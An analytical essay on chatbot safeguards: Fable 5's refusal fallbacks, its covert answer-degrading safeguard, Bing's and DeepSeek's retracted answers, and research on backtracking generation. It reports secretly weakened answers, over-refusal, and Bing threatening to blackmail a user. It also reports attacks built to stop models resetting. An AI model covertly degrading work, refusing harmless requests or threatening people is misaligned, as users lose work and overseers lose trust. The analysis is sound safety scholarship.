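| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The overall index barely changed because its tasks rarely involve the flagged subjects. On GPQA Diamond, the gap means that Fable refused, and Opus 4.8 then correctly answered, about 38% of all the questions. These are exam questions in physics, chemistry and biology, so few of the refusals can have prevented any harm. Users with fallback on lost little, though, because Opus answered nearly all the refused questions correctly.

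Handing over to another model may reduce performance more on long tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models includes Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks. Fable 5 hit a refusal in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those. Fable scored 84.3%, against 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone. Fable therefore kept less than a third of Mythos's lead over Opus, although almost four in five trials ran without a switch. The flagged tasks may have been the ones where the stronger model helped most, or changing models partway through may itself lower performance. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since each score has a margin of error of a few points.

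Users complained about false alarms from the first day. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". One user wrote that Fable failed to complete a security review it had suggested itself. Another objected to the automatic switch to Opus, saying that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would have asked Opus.

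In biology, many of these blocks, such as when a user asked about a blood test and got Opus, came from a rule that Anthropic knew was too broad. Two months later, Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A narrower classifier would have taken more research, and waiting for it would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

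The August update narrowed the rule. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider Fable usable for professional biology research.

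The 85% reduction counts all biology fallbacks, whether or not they were justified. It doesn't show what share of the remaining fallbacks are false alarms, or whether the narrower classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one. But if the new classifier catches nearly as many harmful requests, a reduction this large suggests that most of the original fallbacks prevented no harm.

### The safeguard users couldn't see

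Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that worked without telling the user. When asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips, Fable would give a worse answer instead of refusing or handing the request to Opus. Anthropic described this in the 319-page system card, and Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

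Anthropic named three ways it could weaken an answer. It could alter the prompt before the model read it. It could use a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. Or it could apply a small set of extra trained weights, a technique called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

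So Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but not when it acted. A developer who checked every answer for a refusal code would have found none, because the model would have appeared to finish normally.

The safety argument for the restriction was that Anthropic could otherwise speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical safeguard would also affect people who ignored the terms.

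Anthropic made a separate decision to hide the safeguard. ClaudeDevs, its account for developers on the social network X, gave the reasoning in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. People can test which requests trigger a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust before release, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly and interrupt very few harmless requests.

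This argument has some merit, since a visible block does give an attacker feedback. But competitors could already learn from the system card what to look for. A company training large models could have compared Fable's answers with those of other models and noticed a drop in quality. A student or small research group would have been less likely to make that comparison, so the secrecy would probably have misled them more than the companies it was meant to slow down.

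Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to the secrecy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, however frustrating they were. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic hadn't also used an ordinary classifier for AI research, and took the difference in treatment as a sign that the company was protecting its market position. He also said he could no longer trust the model for his own work.

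The 0.03% figure doesn't account for that loss of trust. If three requests in 10,000 get a weakened answer and nobody knows which three, everyone who works on language models has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberately weakened. People also can't report false alarms they can't see, so outsiders would have had no way to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few. Testers would have been unable to identify the weakened answers too, whereas visible fallbacks at least let them separate the answers by model, as Vals AI and others did.

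Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that if the leading company uses its best model for frontier research and hinders everyone else, the frontier still advances and the company's lead grows. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a post in which he proposed the reverse, that the leading lab not use its top model for frontier research but let everyone else do so. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the policy would hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said that the safeguard targeted only frontier model development and would not affect the vast majority of AI research.

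Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried about the policy's effect on AI safety more broadly. He wrote that it strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch and published a fuller explanation on June 11. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. ClaudeDevs wrote, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why", and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The company maintained its argument for secrecy, warning that a visible safeguard would be easier to work around and that keeping it robust would mean more false alarms while the classifiers improved. Users could now report false alarms from the app or through an appeal form.

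The change answered Lambert's main objection, though he wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. It didn't address Howard's, because the restriction stayed. Anthropic told Fortune that such terms are standard in the industry and that, for national-security reasons, it did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips and erode the lead of the US and its allies. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

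The extra false alarms that Anthropic predicted seem to have been temporary. By September 2026, the company counted frontier model development among the categories with few false alarms and was confident enough to charge for blocks in it. Anthropic hasn't given a false-alarm rate for the category, but its judgement suggests that a visible classifier could work well enough after a few months of work.

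## Deleting an answer the user has already seen

When Fable hands a half-finished answer to Opus, the text Fable has written stays on the screen. Some other services remove text they have already displayed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot did so in February 2023 and DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and people noticed because they were reading the text when it disappeared.

### Bing's vanishing messages

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search-engine chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on February 7, 2023. The next week Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published the transcript of a two-hour conversation with it. Roose had asked about its "shadow self", the psychiatrist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. The chatbot replied that its shadow self would hack banks and nuclear plants, and the words then vanished, according to BigDATAwire's *Has Microsoft’s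 New Bing ‘Chat Mode’ Already Gone Off the Rails?* (2023). Its description of a fantasy about making a deadly virus also vanished. The British radio station LBC quoted the start of a notice that replaced one message: "Sorry, I don't have enough knowledge to talk about this."

Bing's chatbot sent Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, a message threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin him, and the message then disappeared. The public knows about it because Lazar had recorded the screen, and Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) relies on that recording.

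Both articles describe the chatbot as deleting its own words, but a separate filter more likely deleted them, because a model in the ordinary generation loop can only add text. The deletions didn't calm the conversation, and the chatbot later told Roose that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. Microsoft addressed the behaviour itself by limiting users to five questions per session and 50 per day, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model.

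### DeepSeek's two-second answers

DeepSeek's deletions were easier to predict because they followed the subjects the Chinese government censors. Meyer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that the app replaced its account of the Tiananmen Square massacre with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The app also typed out several paragraphs on abuses against the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, then replaced them with the same line.

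A few days later, the German broadcaster DW published a longer test, *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025), which put the same questions to the chatbot in English and Chinese. In English, a 662-word answer on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state disappeared seconds after the model finished it. A 677-word answer on Xinjiang and an 800-word answer on Tibet each lasted about two seconds. The filter had less to delete in Chinese, because most answers repeated the government's position or avoided the question.

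The 662-word answer was on the screen while the model was writing it, as well as for the two seconds after it finished. At 50 tokens a second, the model would take about 18 seconds to write it, which gives the user about 20 seconds to read. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would read about 80 words in that time, or an eighth of the answer, while a screen recording would capture all of it. How much the user loses therefore depends on whether they expected the deletion, and DW's article ends by advising readers to save their answers quickly.

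DeepSeek was still deleting answers months later. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) describes tests it ran in 2025, apparently in July or later. RSF asked for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. DeepSeek named several scientists, then began the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Peace Prize. After "Liu" appeared, the whole list vanished. Halting generation at that point would have left the scientists' names on the screen.

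RSF got nearly the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Chinese, whereas Li had earlier received long, informative answers in English. DeepSeek may have restricted its English answers more between the two tests, but the tests also used different questions.

### What five services sent and what their pages displayed

Watching the screen doesn't show how much text had reached the user's device. Ablove and colleagues measured this by comparing the page with the network traffic behind it. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship and put each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries.

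From March 9 to 16, 2025, the researchers sent each query five times to each of five services, for 6,000 runs in total. A program opened a new chat, typed the query one character at a time as a person would, and saved the text on the page. If the recorded traffic contained answer text that the page no longer displayed, the service had blocked the answer at the output stage.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once (of 240) | Share of blocks at the output stage | What an output block does to the answer |
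|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 78.6% | Hides most of it |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 62.2% | Replaces it with an error message |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% | Replaces it with an error message |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% | Replaces it with an error message |
| Doubao | 14 | 11% | Cuts it off and adds an apology |

Most other blocks came before the answer began, either on the prompt or, at Kimi and Baidu-Chat, during or after a web search. Output blocks count as retractions only at DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and even there the text wasn't always visible before it was blocked.

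At DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average almost as long as unblocked ones, so the user's device had received nearly the whole answer. Kimi's filter acted earlier, and more of the answer was missing. In their conference slides, Ablove and colleagues give the example of a Baidu-Chat response about the Cultural Revolution. The server sent about 250 words, but the page displayed only the first 28. Most of the hidden text was bland, though it called Mao Zedong an "absolute ruler".

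These filters therefore hid the information from users who looked only at the page, but not from anyone able to inspect the traffic. The researchers warn that the leaks may not last, since all five services changed during the first months of 2025.

Output blocks were also inconsistent. Across the services, 349 queries triggered at least one output block, but only 29 of them (about 8%) did so in all five runs. Prompt blocks were far more consistent, with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocking the same prompts every time.

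The difference could arise even if the output filters weren't erratic, because a prompt filter reads the same words in every run, while an output filter reads a new answer each time. If each answer to a question independently has a 60% chance of containing something the filter rejects, the chance of five rejections in a row is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Questions that nearly always produce the same forbidden words should be blocked more consistently, and they were. "Who is the leader of China?" almost inevitably produces the name Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek blocked its own answer in at least four of the five runs in every language.

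Because the blocking is inconsistent, a user can ask the same question on two different days and have the answer deleted only once. Kimi blocked answers to 82 queries a total of 203 times, or about 2.5 times per query in five runs.

Web searches may have made some answers more likely to be blocked, possibly by bringing forbidden material into them. When DeepSeek completed a search, its filter blocked 73.5% of the answers at the output stage, compared with 11.7% when it skipped the search. Of the 33 DeepSeek runs that retrieved a Wikipedia page, 27 ended in an output block. But DeepSeek searched in only about 15% of runs, and it may have done so mainly for questions whose answers would have been blocked anyway. Qwen searched almost every time and blocked only 5.3% of the resulting answers at the output stage.

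The searches leaked information too. DeepSeek's server sent an average of 18 links per search and Kimi's sent 27. Even when the filter then blocked the answer, the links had already reached the device.

Because the researchers chose questions that were likely to be censored, their figures don't show how often someone asking for a recipe or help with homework would see an answer disappear. The study also covers only one week. RSF's later tests confirm that DeepSeek continued to retract answers, but they don't include a rate to compare with the March figure.

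### The duty to remove illegal content in China

Chinese law explicitly mentions removal. Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly take measures "such as stopping generation, stopping transmission, and removal" (unofficial English translation). The provider must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities.

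The definition of illegal content is broad. Article 4 covers content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with obscenity and false information. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a company can't defend itself by saying that a model wrote it. Penalties include an order to suspend the service.

A Chinese provider therefore has a good reason to delete an answer as well as halt it. Halting would cover the first two measures but not removal. The three measures seem to be examples, since they follow the words "such as", and "promptly" sets no deadline, but a cautious company would probably take all three. Baidu-Chat's design fits the text of Article 14 less well because its server still generates and transmits the whole answer.

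Speed is a likelier reason than the law for DeepSeek to show users text that it later deletes. If it checked each complete answer before displaying it, it would have nothing to remove, and it would comply better with Article 4, which forbids the content however briefly it appears. Ablove and colleagues note that filters have to balance effectiveness against delay, and they see the services as caught between Chinese censorship rules and competition with chatbots abroad. Article 14 sets out what a provider must do when prohibited content gets past its checks, which will happen often if the service streams answers before checking them in full.

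The law also doesn't explain deletions outside China. Article 2 limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China, yet Li was writing for a German broadcaster, and Ablove and colleagues ran their main tests from the United States. They found that the services blocked prompts just as consistently when tested from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies presumably find it simpler, or safer, to run one filter for everybody.

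Habit may also be part of the explanation. Chinese social media companies have long scanned posts for listed words and removed those that match, as ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* describes. Removing a post makes sense even after some people have read it, because thousands more might otherwise see it later. That reason usually doesn't apply to a private chat, where the only reader has been there from the start. But Microsoft's chatbot deleted messages in 2023 without any Chinese law requiring it, so a retraction can happen simply because the filter finishes checking after the text is displayed.

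### When deleting does more good than harm

The argument for retraction has three premises. First, the text does harm if the user continues to see it or keeps it. Second, deleting it prevents some of that harm. Third, the harm prevented outweighs the loss of text and trust.

The right comparison is with a halt, since both stop the model from writing more. Let H be the harm that the visible text would do if the service halted the answer and left it there, and let r be the share of that harm that a deletion prevents. Let q be the share of deletions that are correct. A false alarm costs the user C, the value of a harmless answer. Every deletion also costs T, which covers the loss of trust and any harmless text that disappears with the harmful part, like the scientists' names in RSF's test. Deleting is better than halting if

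q r H > (1 − q) C + T

Suppose C is 1, T is 0.5 and four in five deletions are correct. If a deletion prevents 70% of the remaining harm, it is worthwhile when H is above 1.25. If it prevents only 10%, H has to be above 8.75. The numbers are invented, but they show why the kind of text matters so much, since both H and r vary widely from one kind to another.

**Usable instructions.** Someone following long instructions has to reread them, so keeping the text matters more than having glimpsed it. Deletion can therefore work quite well against a user who isn't prepared for it. Someone who loses a complicated procedure after reading an eighth of it probably can't carry it out.

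Deleting a displayed answer works badly against anyone who expects it. Lazar kept a copy of Bing's threats by recording the screen. Software that reads the stream directly may keep everything automatically. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reproduces the output of an AI agent that was summarising research on censorship in DeepSeek's model when its answer broke off mid-sentence. A stock refusal in Chinese followed, but the unfinished summary remains above it.

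So r is low for the people a provider should worry about most. For a weapon recipe, H may be so large that deletion is still worthwhile, since its drawbacks are small by comparison and it might stop a careless or impulsive user. Deletion is therefore a reasonable last resort, as in Microsoft's advice to developers who use Azure's asynchronous filter, but it is a poor substitute for holding the text back, which works equally well on prepared and unprepared users.

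Distressing text, such as a threat or a cruel remark, does much of its harm as soon as someone reads it, and deleting it cannot undo that harm. Deletion can keep the text from being read again, which may matter a good deal to someone who would otherwise keep returning to the message, or to a parent whose child uses the same device.

But the message is also evidence that a user may need to support a complaint. Without his recording, Lazar would have had trouble persuading anyone that a search engine's chatbot had threatened him. Changing the subject also ignores the person's distress. It would be better for the service to hide the message behind a warning, acknowledge that the chatbot should not have written it, and let the user reopen or report it. That prevents most accidental rereading and damages trust far less than deletion does.

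A false claim does harm when the user believes it, and the belief may survive the deletion. Psychologists have studied a similar problem with corrections to news reports. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994 as *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The effect was weaker when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson.

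This is only an analogy, since the readers saw news messages and not a chatbot's answers. If anything, it overstates how well deleting an answer works, because Johnson and Seifert's readers were told plainly that the earlier message was wrong. A chatbot that replaces its answer with "Let's talk about something else" doesn't tell the user that the deleted text was false or give a correction. If a chatbot has given the wrong dose of a medicine, the user needs the right dose and a clear statement that the first one was wrong. A user who has only seen the number vanish may still remember it and act on it.

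Deleting a false answer can make it more believable. People who have watched DeepSeek delete accurate answers about history may conclude that deleted answers are probably true.

**Legally banned speech.** Some bans protect a particular person, such as a court order against publishing a crime victim's name. If a chatbot reveals the name, deleting it prevents real harm by making the user less likely to copy it or pass it on, though the user may still remember it. The provider could remove just the name and leave the rest of the answer.

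The Tiananmen deletions are different because an accurate account of the massacre doesn't injure the reader. The Chinese government would object that such accounts endanger social stability, but anyone who rejects that claim must also reject the first premise, so it no longer matters how well the deletion works. For the company, however, H is the risk of losing permission to operate. Removing the text reduces that risk even if the user has read every word, so retraction can be rational for a provider without helping its users.

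For all four kinds, the downside of deletion depends on how often the filter is wrong. Because a mistaken deletion harms the user more than a mistaken halt, a provider could reasonably set a higher threshold for deleting. It would stop the stream when the filter's confidence is fairly high, but remove displayed text only when that confidence is almost total and the harm is serious.

### Does deletion advertise what it removes?

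A common objection is that deletion draws attention to what it removes, and the record so far supports this. Bing's deleted messages reached far more people through the press than Roose and Lazar could have told themselves, and DeepSeek's vanishing answers led journalists to try one forbidden topic after another. A deletion also reveals that the model can write the text. With Tiananmen, this only embarrasses the company, but with a dangerous procedure, an attacker learns that the filter is the only obstacle. Anthropic made a related argument for Fable's invisible safeguards, saying that visible ones are easier to work around.

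Defenders of visible deletion can reply that the user at least learns that something is missing. Silent withholding gives no such sign, and it seems to be common. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek openly blocked only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics, by returning an error or an empty answer. Yet the model's reasoning often contained material that its final answer left out, especially when the question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people.

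Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang had been dismissed as China's foreign minister. In four of five runs, Qwen mentioned the official explanation and reports of an affair. In the other run, it said that he had not been dismissed and that the change was a normal rotation of officials. No text disappeared and no warning appeared, so a user who received only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

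CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 political questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the time, against at most 3% for the Western ones. Their answers were also shorter, and some left out key information or invented facts. Readers who don't already know the subject can't spot these omissions as they can a refusal.

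People are better off knowing when a service has withheld something, but the service can tell them without first showing the text and then deleting it. It could hold the answer back while the guard checks it and, if the guard flags it, display a notice that gives the general reason and a way to appeal.

The notices in these cases were much less informative. DeepSeek's claim that the subject was beyond its scope was untrue, since the model had just written hundreds of words about it. Qwen's notice mixed a content warning with a message about a connection problem. In the *Agents of Chaos* log, the reason for stopping is "An unknown error occurred". Users learned what had happened only because the filter was slow. If DeepSeek kept the same notice but checked answers before displaying them, its users would have no sign that the model had written an answer.

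## Methods that need to revise text already written

DeepSeek's app deletes answers because its filter finishes after the text is on the screen. In some safety methods, deletion is a routine part of generation, and the model or the software around it discards an unsafe passage and writes a better one. This works well as long as nobody has read the passage, but the server can't remove text from the user's screen unnoticed.

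### Choosing among answers and rewinding

In best-of-K, the model writes K complete answers to the same question, a scoring model ranks them, and the server sends the best. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that the model has to finish all K answers before the server can send one. Even if the model writes them in parallel, the user waits at least as long as with whole-answer checking.

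Mudgal and colleagues' alternative is to choose block by block. The model writes K versions of the next few tokens, a scorer estimates how good the finished answer would be after each, and the model continues from the best one. The scorer is a forecaster, like StreamGuard. With 25-token blocks at 50 tokens a second, the first text could appear after half a second. The method also matched the scores of best-of-K with a K up to ten times smaller. But each choice is final, and if all K versions of a block are bad, the method still picks one.

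*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the model look further ahead. The model generates several continuations, evaluates whether each is harmful, and rewinds to try others before fixing the next few tokens permanently. With LLaMA 30B, an early open-weight model, this raised the share of harmless answers from 82% to 97%, while having the model pick the one it rated best from 500 complete answers reached only 88%. RAIN could stream, because it rewinds only text that isn't yet fixed, but it takes about four times as long as ordinary generation. It also relies on the model's judgement of its own text. The largest LLaMA-2 model judged harmfulness correctly 98% of the time, but the smallest managed only 52%, barely better than chance.

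*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses an outside guard to judge each claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the guard flags a claim, the software rewinds to the end of the previous one and the model tries again. This took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when the guard reused its earlier calculations, compared with over 40 for best-of-10. A guard model also scored the answers as safer.

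A server could display each claim as soon as it passes, because the software never rewinds past it. But keeping approved claims can skew the mix of answers, a drawback that Kang and colleagues overlook. They state a theorem that, under certain assumptions, rewinding claim by claim gives the same mix as discarding every failed answer and starting over. This isn't true in general. Suppose the model has two equally likely openings, both harmless. After the first, only one continuation in 100 is safe, and after the second, all of them are. The first opening would appear in about 1% of the final answers if the software started over after each failure, but in half of them if it rewound one claim, because it would keep the opening and retry only what follows.

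The guard can also make a mistake on every retry. If it misses one harmful continuation in 100, about half of the continuations it eventually accepts after the first opening will be harmful. The remedy is to change the opening, which a server can't do unnoticed if the user has already read it.

### Starting again after a reset token

A model can also learn to undo its own text. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that emits a special reset token when it recognises that its answer has become unsafe, then starts again from the beginning. Asked for a manifesto urging workers to use violence, the model wrote "Sure," then reset and asked the user to explain what they wanted in a non-violent way. The software returns only the text after the reset. The discarded fragment stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer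 second attempt.

Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Each example contains a request and the start of a harmful answer, cut at a point where a guard already classifies it as unsafe. The model learns to follow this with the reset token and a safe answer, but not to write the harmful start itself. The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. In some pairs, the better answer starts unsafely and then resets. In others, the better answer is safe throughout, and the worse one drops a safe opening and gives a harmful answer instead.

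Llama-3-8B learned to reset mainly in the second stage. It reset on 0.2% of the safety test's 1,033 prompts after the first stage alone and on 49.9% after both. After both stages, it gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. It also scored 7.12 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, compared with 6.68 for the model without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, resets lowered the rate of harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 5.20 to 4.96.

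Resetting on half the prompts seems excessive when the comparison model gave harmful answers to only one in 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes reset after safe text. In one of their examples, the model refuses a request, resets, and refuses again in different words. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

The paper doesn't discuss streaming. Its software waits until generation is complete to discard the text written before a reset, so the user would see nothing until then. The researchers report that resets delayed the first useful token by about a second on average in the safety test. But this delay can be measured only in hindsight, because a useful token can't be identified on a live server until the model has finished without resetting.

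### Returning to a chosen point

Resetting is wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of useful code and a single offensive comment. Its method removes only the comment. The model emits a marker that names the broken policy, then repeats the harmful passage word for word to identify the text to remove. It then emits a second marker, writes a replacement, and continues the answer.

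Sel and colleagues created training data by having a Gemma 2 model write 128,000 questions and answers containing harmful passages, along with a correction for each passage. One example answer, about what makes a good leader, changes "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident". The researchers also added maths problems and general instructions to preserve the trained model's other abilities.

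In a test on 100 answers that had already begun a toxic passage, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B model continued harmfully in 52% of cases, compared with 45% for a version trained to reset and 9% for the BSAFE version. The test gives BSAFE an advantage because the answers have the same form as its training data. Scores on two sets of maths problems hardly changed.

A serious loss of quality in chat answers did not show up in the maths scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), a judge model preferred the ordinary model's chat answers to those of a BSAFE-trained model 71.8% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contained generic, lower-quality answers.

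The BSAFE paper doesn't mention streaming either. A server that streamed every token would show the harmful passage twice, once when the model wrote it and again when the model repeated it. To avoid showing it again, the server would have to recognise the first marker and withhold everything up to the second marker.

### Counting the tokens to remove

The 2026 method avoids the repetition. The model emits one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove, then continues from the last safe point. As in the reset method, the model's internal state still includes the removed text. A separate program edits what the user sees.

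Training again starts with supervised examples. This time the researchers insert a harmful passage at a plausible place in good answers that the model itself wrote. They therefore know exactly how many tokens to remove, and they can use the rest of the original answer as the correct continuation. With this data, chat quality was almost the same as the ordinary model's.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Another language model, the critic, looks for violations and checks whether each deletion was necessary.

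| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a harmless answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and deletes it, leaving a safe and useful answer | +1 |
| Deletes something harmful, but the result is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Writes something harmful and leaves it in place | −1 |

On harmful questions from LMSYS, a collection of chats, the ordinary LLaMA 3 8B gave harmful answers 27% of the time. The rate fell to 16% after the first stage of training and to 1% after both. In a harder test that inserted malicious text partway through, it fell from 81% to 3%. General-knowledge and maths scores stayed within about half a point of the original model's. Even with a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of 98%, the rate of harmful answers on LMSYS rose only to between 2% and 4%.

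This training is a problem for streaming because the model gets the same reward for deleting harmful text as for never writing it. When Sel and colleagues blocked the trained model from deleting, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the ordinary model's 24%. So the model probably still starts many harmful answers and then removes the harmful part. On a stream without a hold-back, the user would see that part before it was deleted. A reward designed for streaming would penalize each harmful token the user sees before the deletion.

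This is the only one of the three papers that addresses streaming. It proposes "maintaining a small buffer" so that the software can remove text before the user sees it, but it doesn't give a size or test one. The new command used an average of 79 fewer tokens per correction than replaying the same corrections in BSAFE's format. Most of that difference presumably comes from not repeating the deleted passage, which would make the average deletion nearly 80 tokens long. This suggests that the buffer would have to hold about 80 tokens to hide an average deletion, a delay of 1.6 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Longer deletions would still be partly visible.

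### A 60-token answer with ten tokens undone

Suppose a model writes 60 tokens, and tokens 31 to 40 are harmful. Right after token 40, it emits a two-token command to remove the last ten tokens. It then writes tokens 41 to 60, so the finished answer has 50 tokens.

| Display policy | On the screen when the command arrives | Harmful tokens seen | First text appears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold-back | Tokens 1 to 40 | 10 | 0.02 s |
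| 15-token hold-back | Tokens 1 to 25 | 0 | 0.32 s |
| Nothing until the end | Nothing | 0 | 1.24 s |

If the app displays tokens without holding any back, it has to remove ten tokens that the user can already see. If it can't remove them, the harmful passage stays on screen, followed by the corrected text.

With a hold-back of 15, the server still has tokens 26 to 40. It deletes the last ten and keeps tokens 26 to 30. The display pauses for about a quarter of a second while the buffer refills, then moves smoothly from token 30 to token 41. The exposure formula gives the same result. Here d is the number of deleted tokens, and L is zero because the model writes no other text while it issues the command. If the model had noticed the harm ten tokens later, d would have been 20 and the user would have seen five harmful tokens.

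When nothing appears until the end, the user sees only the clean answer, but the wait grows with the answer's length.

A reset after token 40 would discard all 40 tokens. With the 15-token hold-back, the user has already seen 25 harmless ones, which the server must either retract or leave above the new answer. To hide every possible reset, the server would have to hold back the whole answer, so it could not stream. BSAFE would remove only the ten harmful tokens, but replacing them would lengthen the pause by 0.2 seconds.

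### Where revision is still possible

**Hidden reasoning.** Many models write private reasoning before they answer. A model can draft a passage there, identify it as harmful, and leave it out of the answer, so the user never sees it. Drafting the full answer this way makes the user wait as long as whole-answer checking does. A short plan takes less time, but it doesn't contain the sentences that might be harmful. Reasoning that ends before the answer begins also can't correct mistakes made in the answer. The method fails if the service displays the reasoning.

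**Held-back text.** *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) withholds the newest text from the user while an outside guard checks the answer. In the main test, the server hides the newest 40 tokens, and the guard checks the answer every 20 tokens. If the guard finds harm, the software deletes the hidden tokens, returns the model to its earlier state, and has it write 40 new ones, up to five times.

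Rewinding and retrying alone reduced the share of harmful answers from the Qwen model only slightly, from about 12% without protection to 10%. The rate fell to 4.5% when the model first had to criticise what it had written, beginning with the words "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the new buffer and becomes part of the answer, so the user may see a sentence break off and turn into an apology. Users waited for an average of 57 tokens in total, or 1.1 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

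Hu and colleagues also compared lengthening the buffer with allowing more retries. For a wait of about 120 tokens, longer buffers cut harmful answers to around 1%, while extra retries with a 20-token buffer left the rate near 4.5%. Retries probably help less because a short buffer can remove only the end of a harmful passage. The start is already on the screen and in the model's context, and a model tends to continue in the direction of its earlier text.

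The hidden buffer in Yu and colleagues' SentGuard could also support rewriting, but it keeps the display only one sentence behind the model, so the same limit would probably apply.

In **visible replacement**, the app replaces text that is already on the screen, with the effects on users described in the previous section. A model that counts the tokens to remove would at least reduce how much text is lost. In RSF's test of DeepSeek, an exact deletion would have removed only Liu Xiaobo's name and kept the scientists' names.

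### When the model fails to notice the harm

A model trained to undo its own text has to detect the harm itself. If it doesn't, it never issues the undo command, and the server releases the harmful text on schedule, however long the hold-back. An outside guard can halt an answer even when the model fails to detect the harm.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user claiming to be a film director asked for a message threatening to ruin an actor's career unless she complied with sexual demands. The model wrote the threats and never reset.

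Deliberate attacks make such failures more common. Under an attack designed to prevent resets, the Llama model reset in only 36.5% of its answers, and 21% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 73% against the comparison model. The later method seems more resistant to attack. An attack that also tried to suppress its deletion command succeeded less than 5% of the time, no more often than the ordinary version of that attack.

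A model can still give a harmful answer after it resets. Under another attack, the Llama model reset in 84.5% of its answers, yet 37% of the attacks succeeded. Only 15.5% of the answers had no reset, so at least 21.5% were harmful despite one. The attacker's prompt was still in the context when the model started again.

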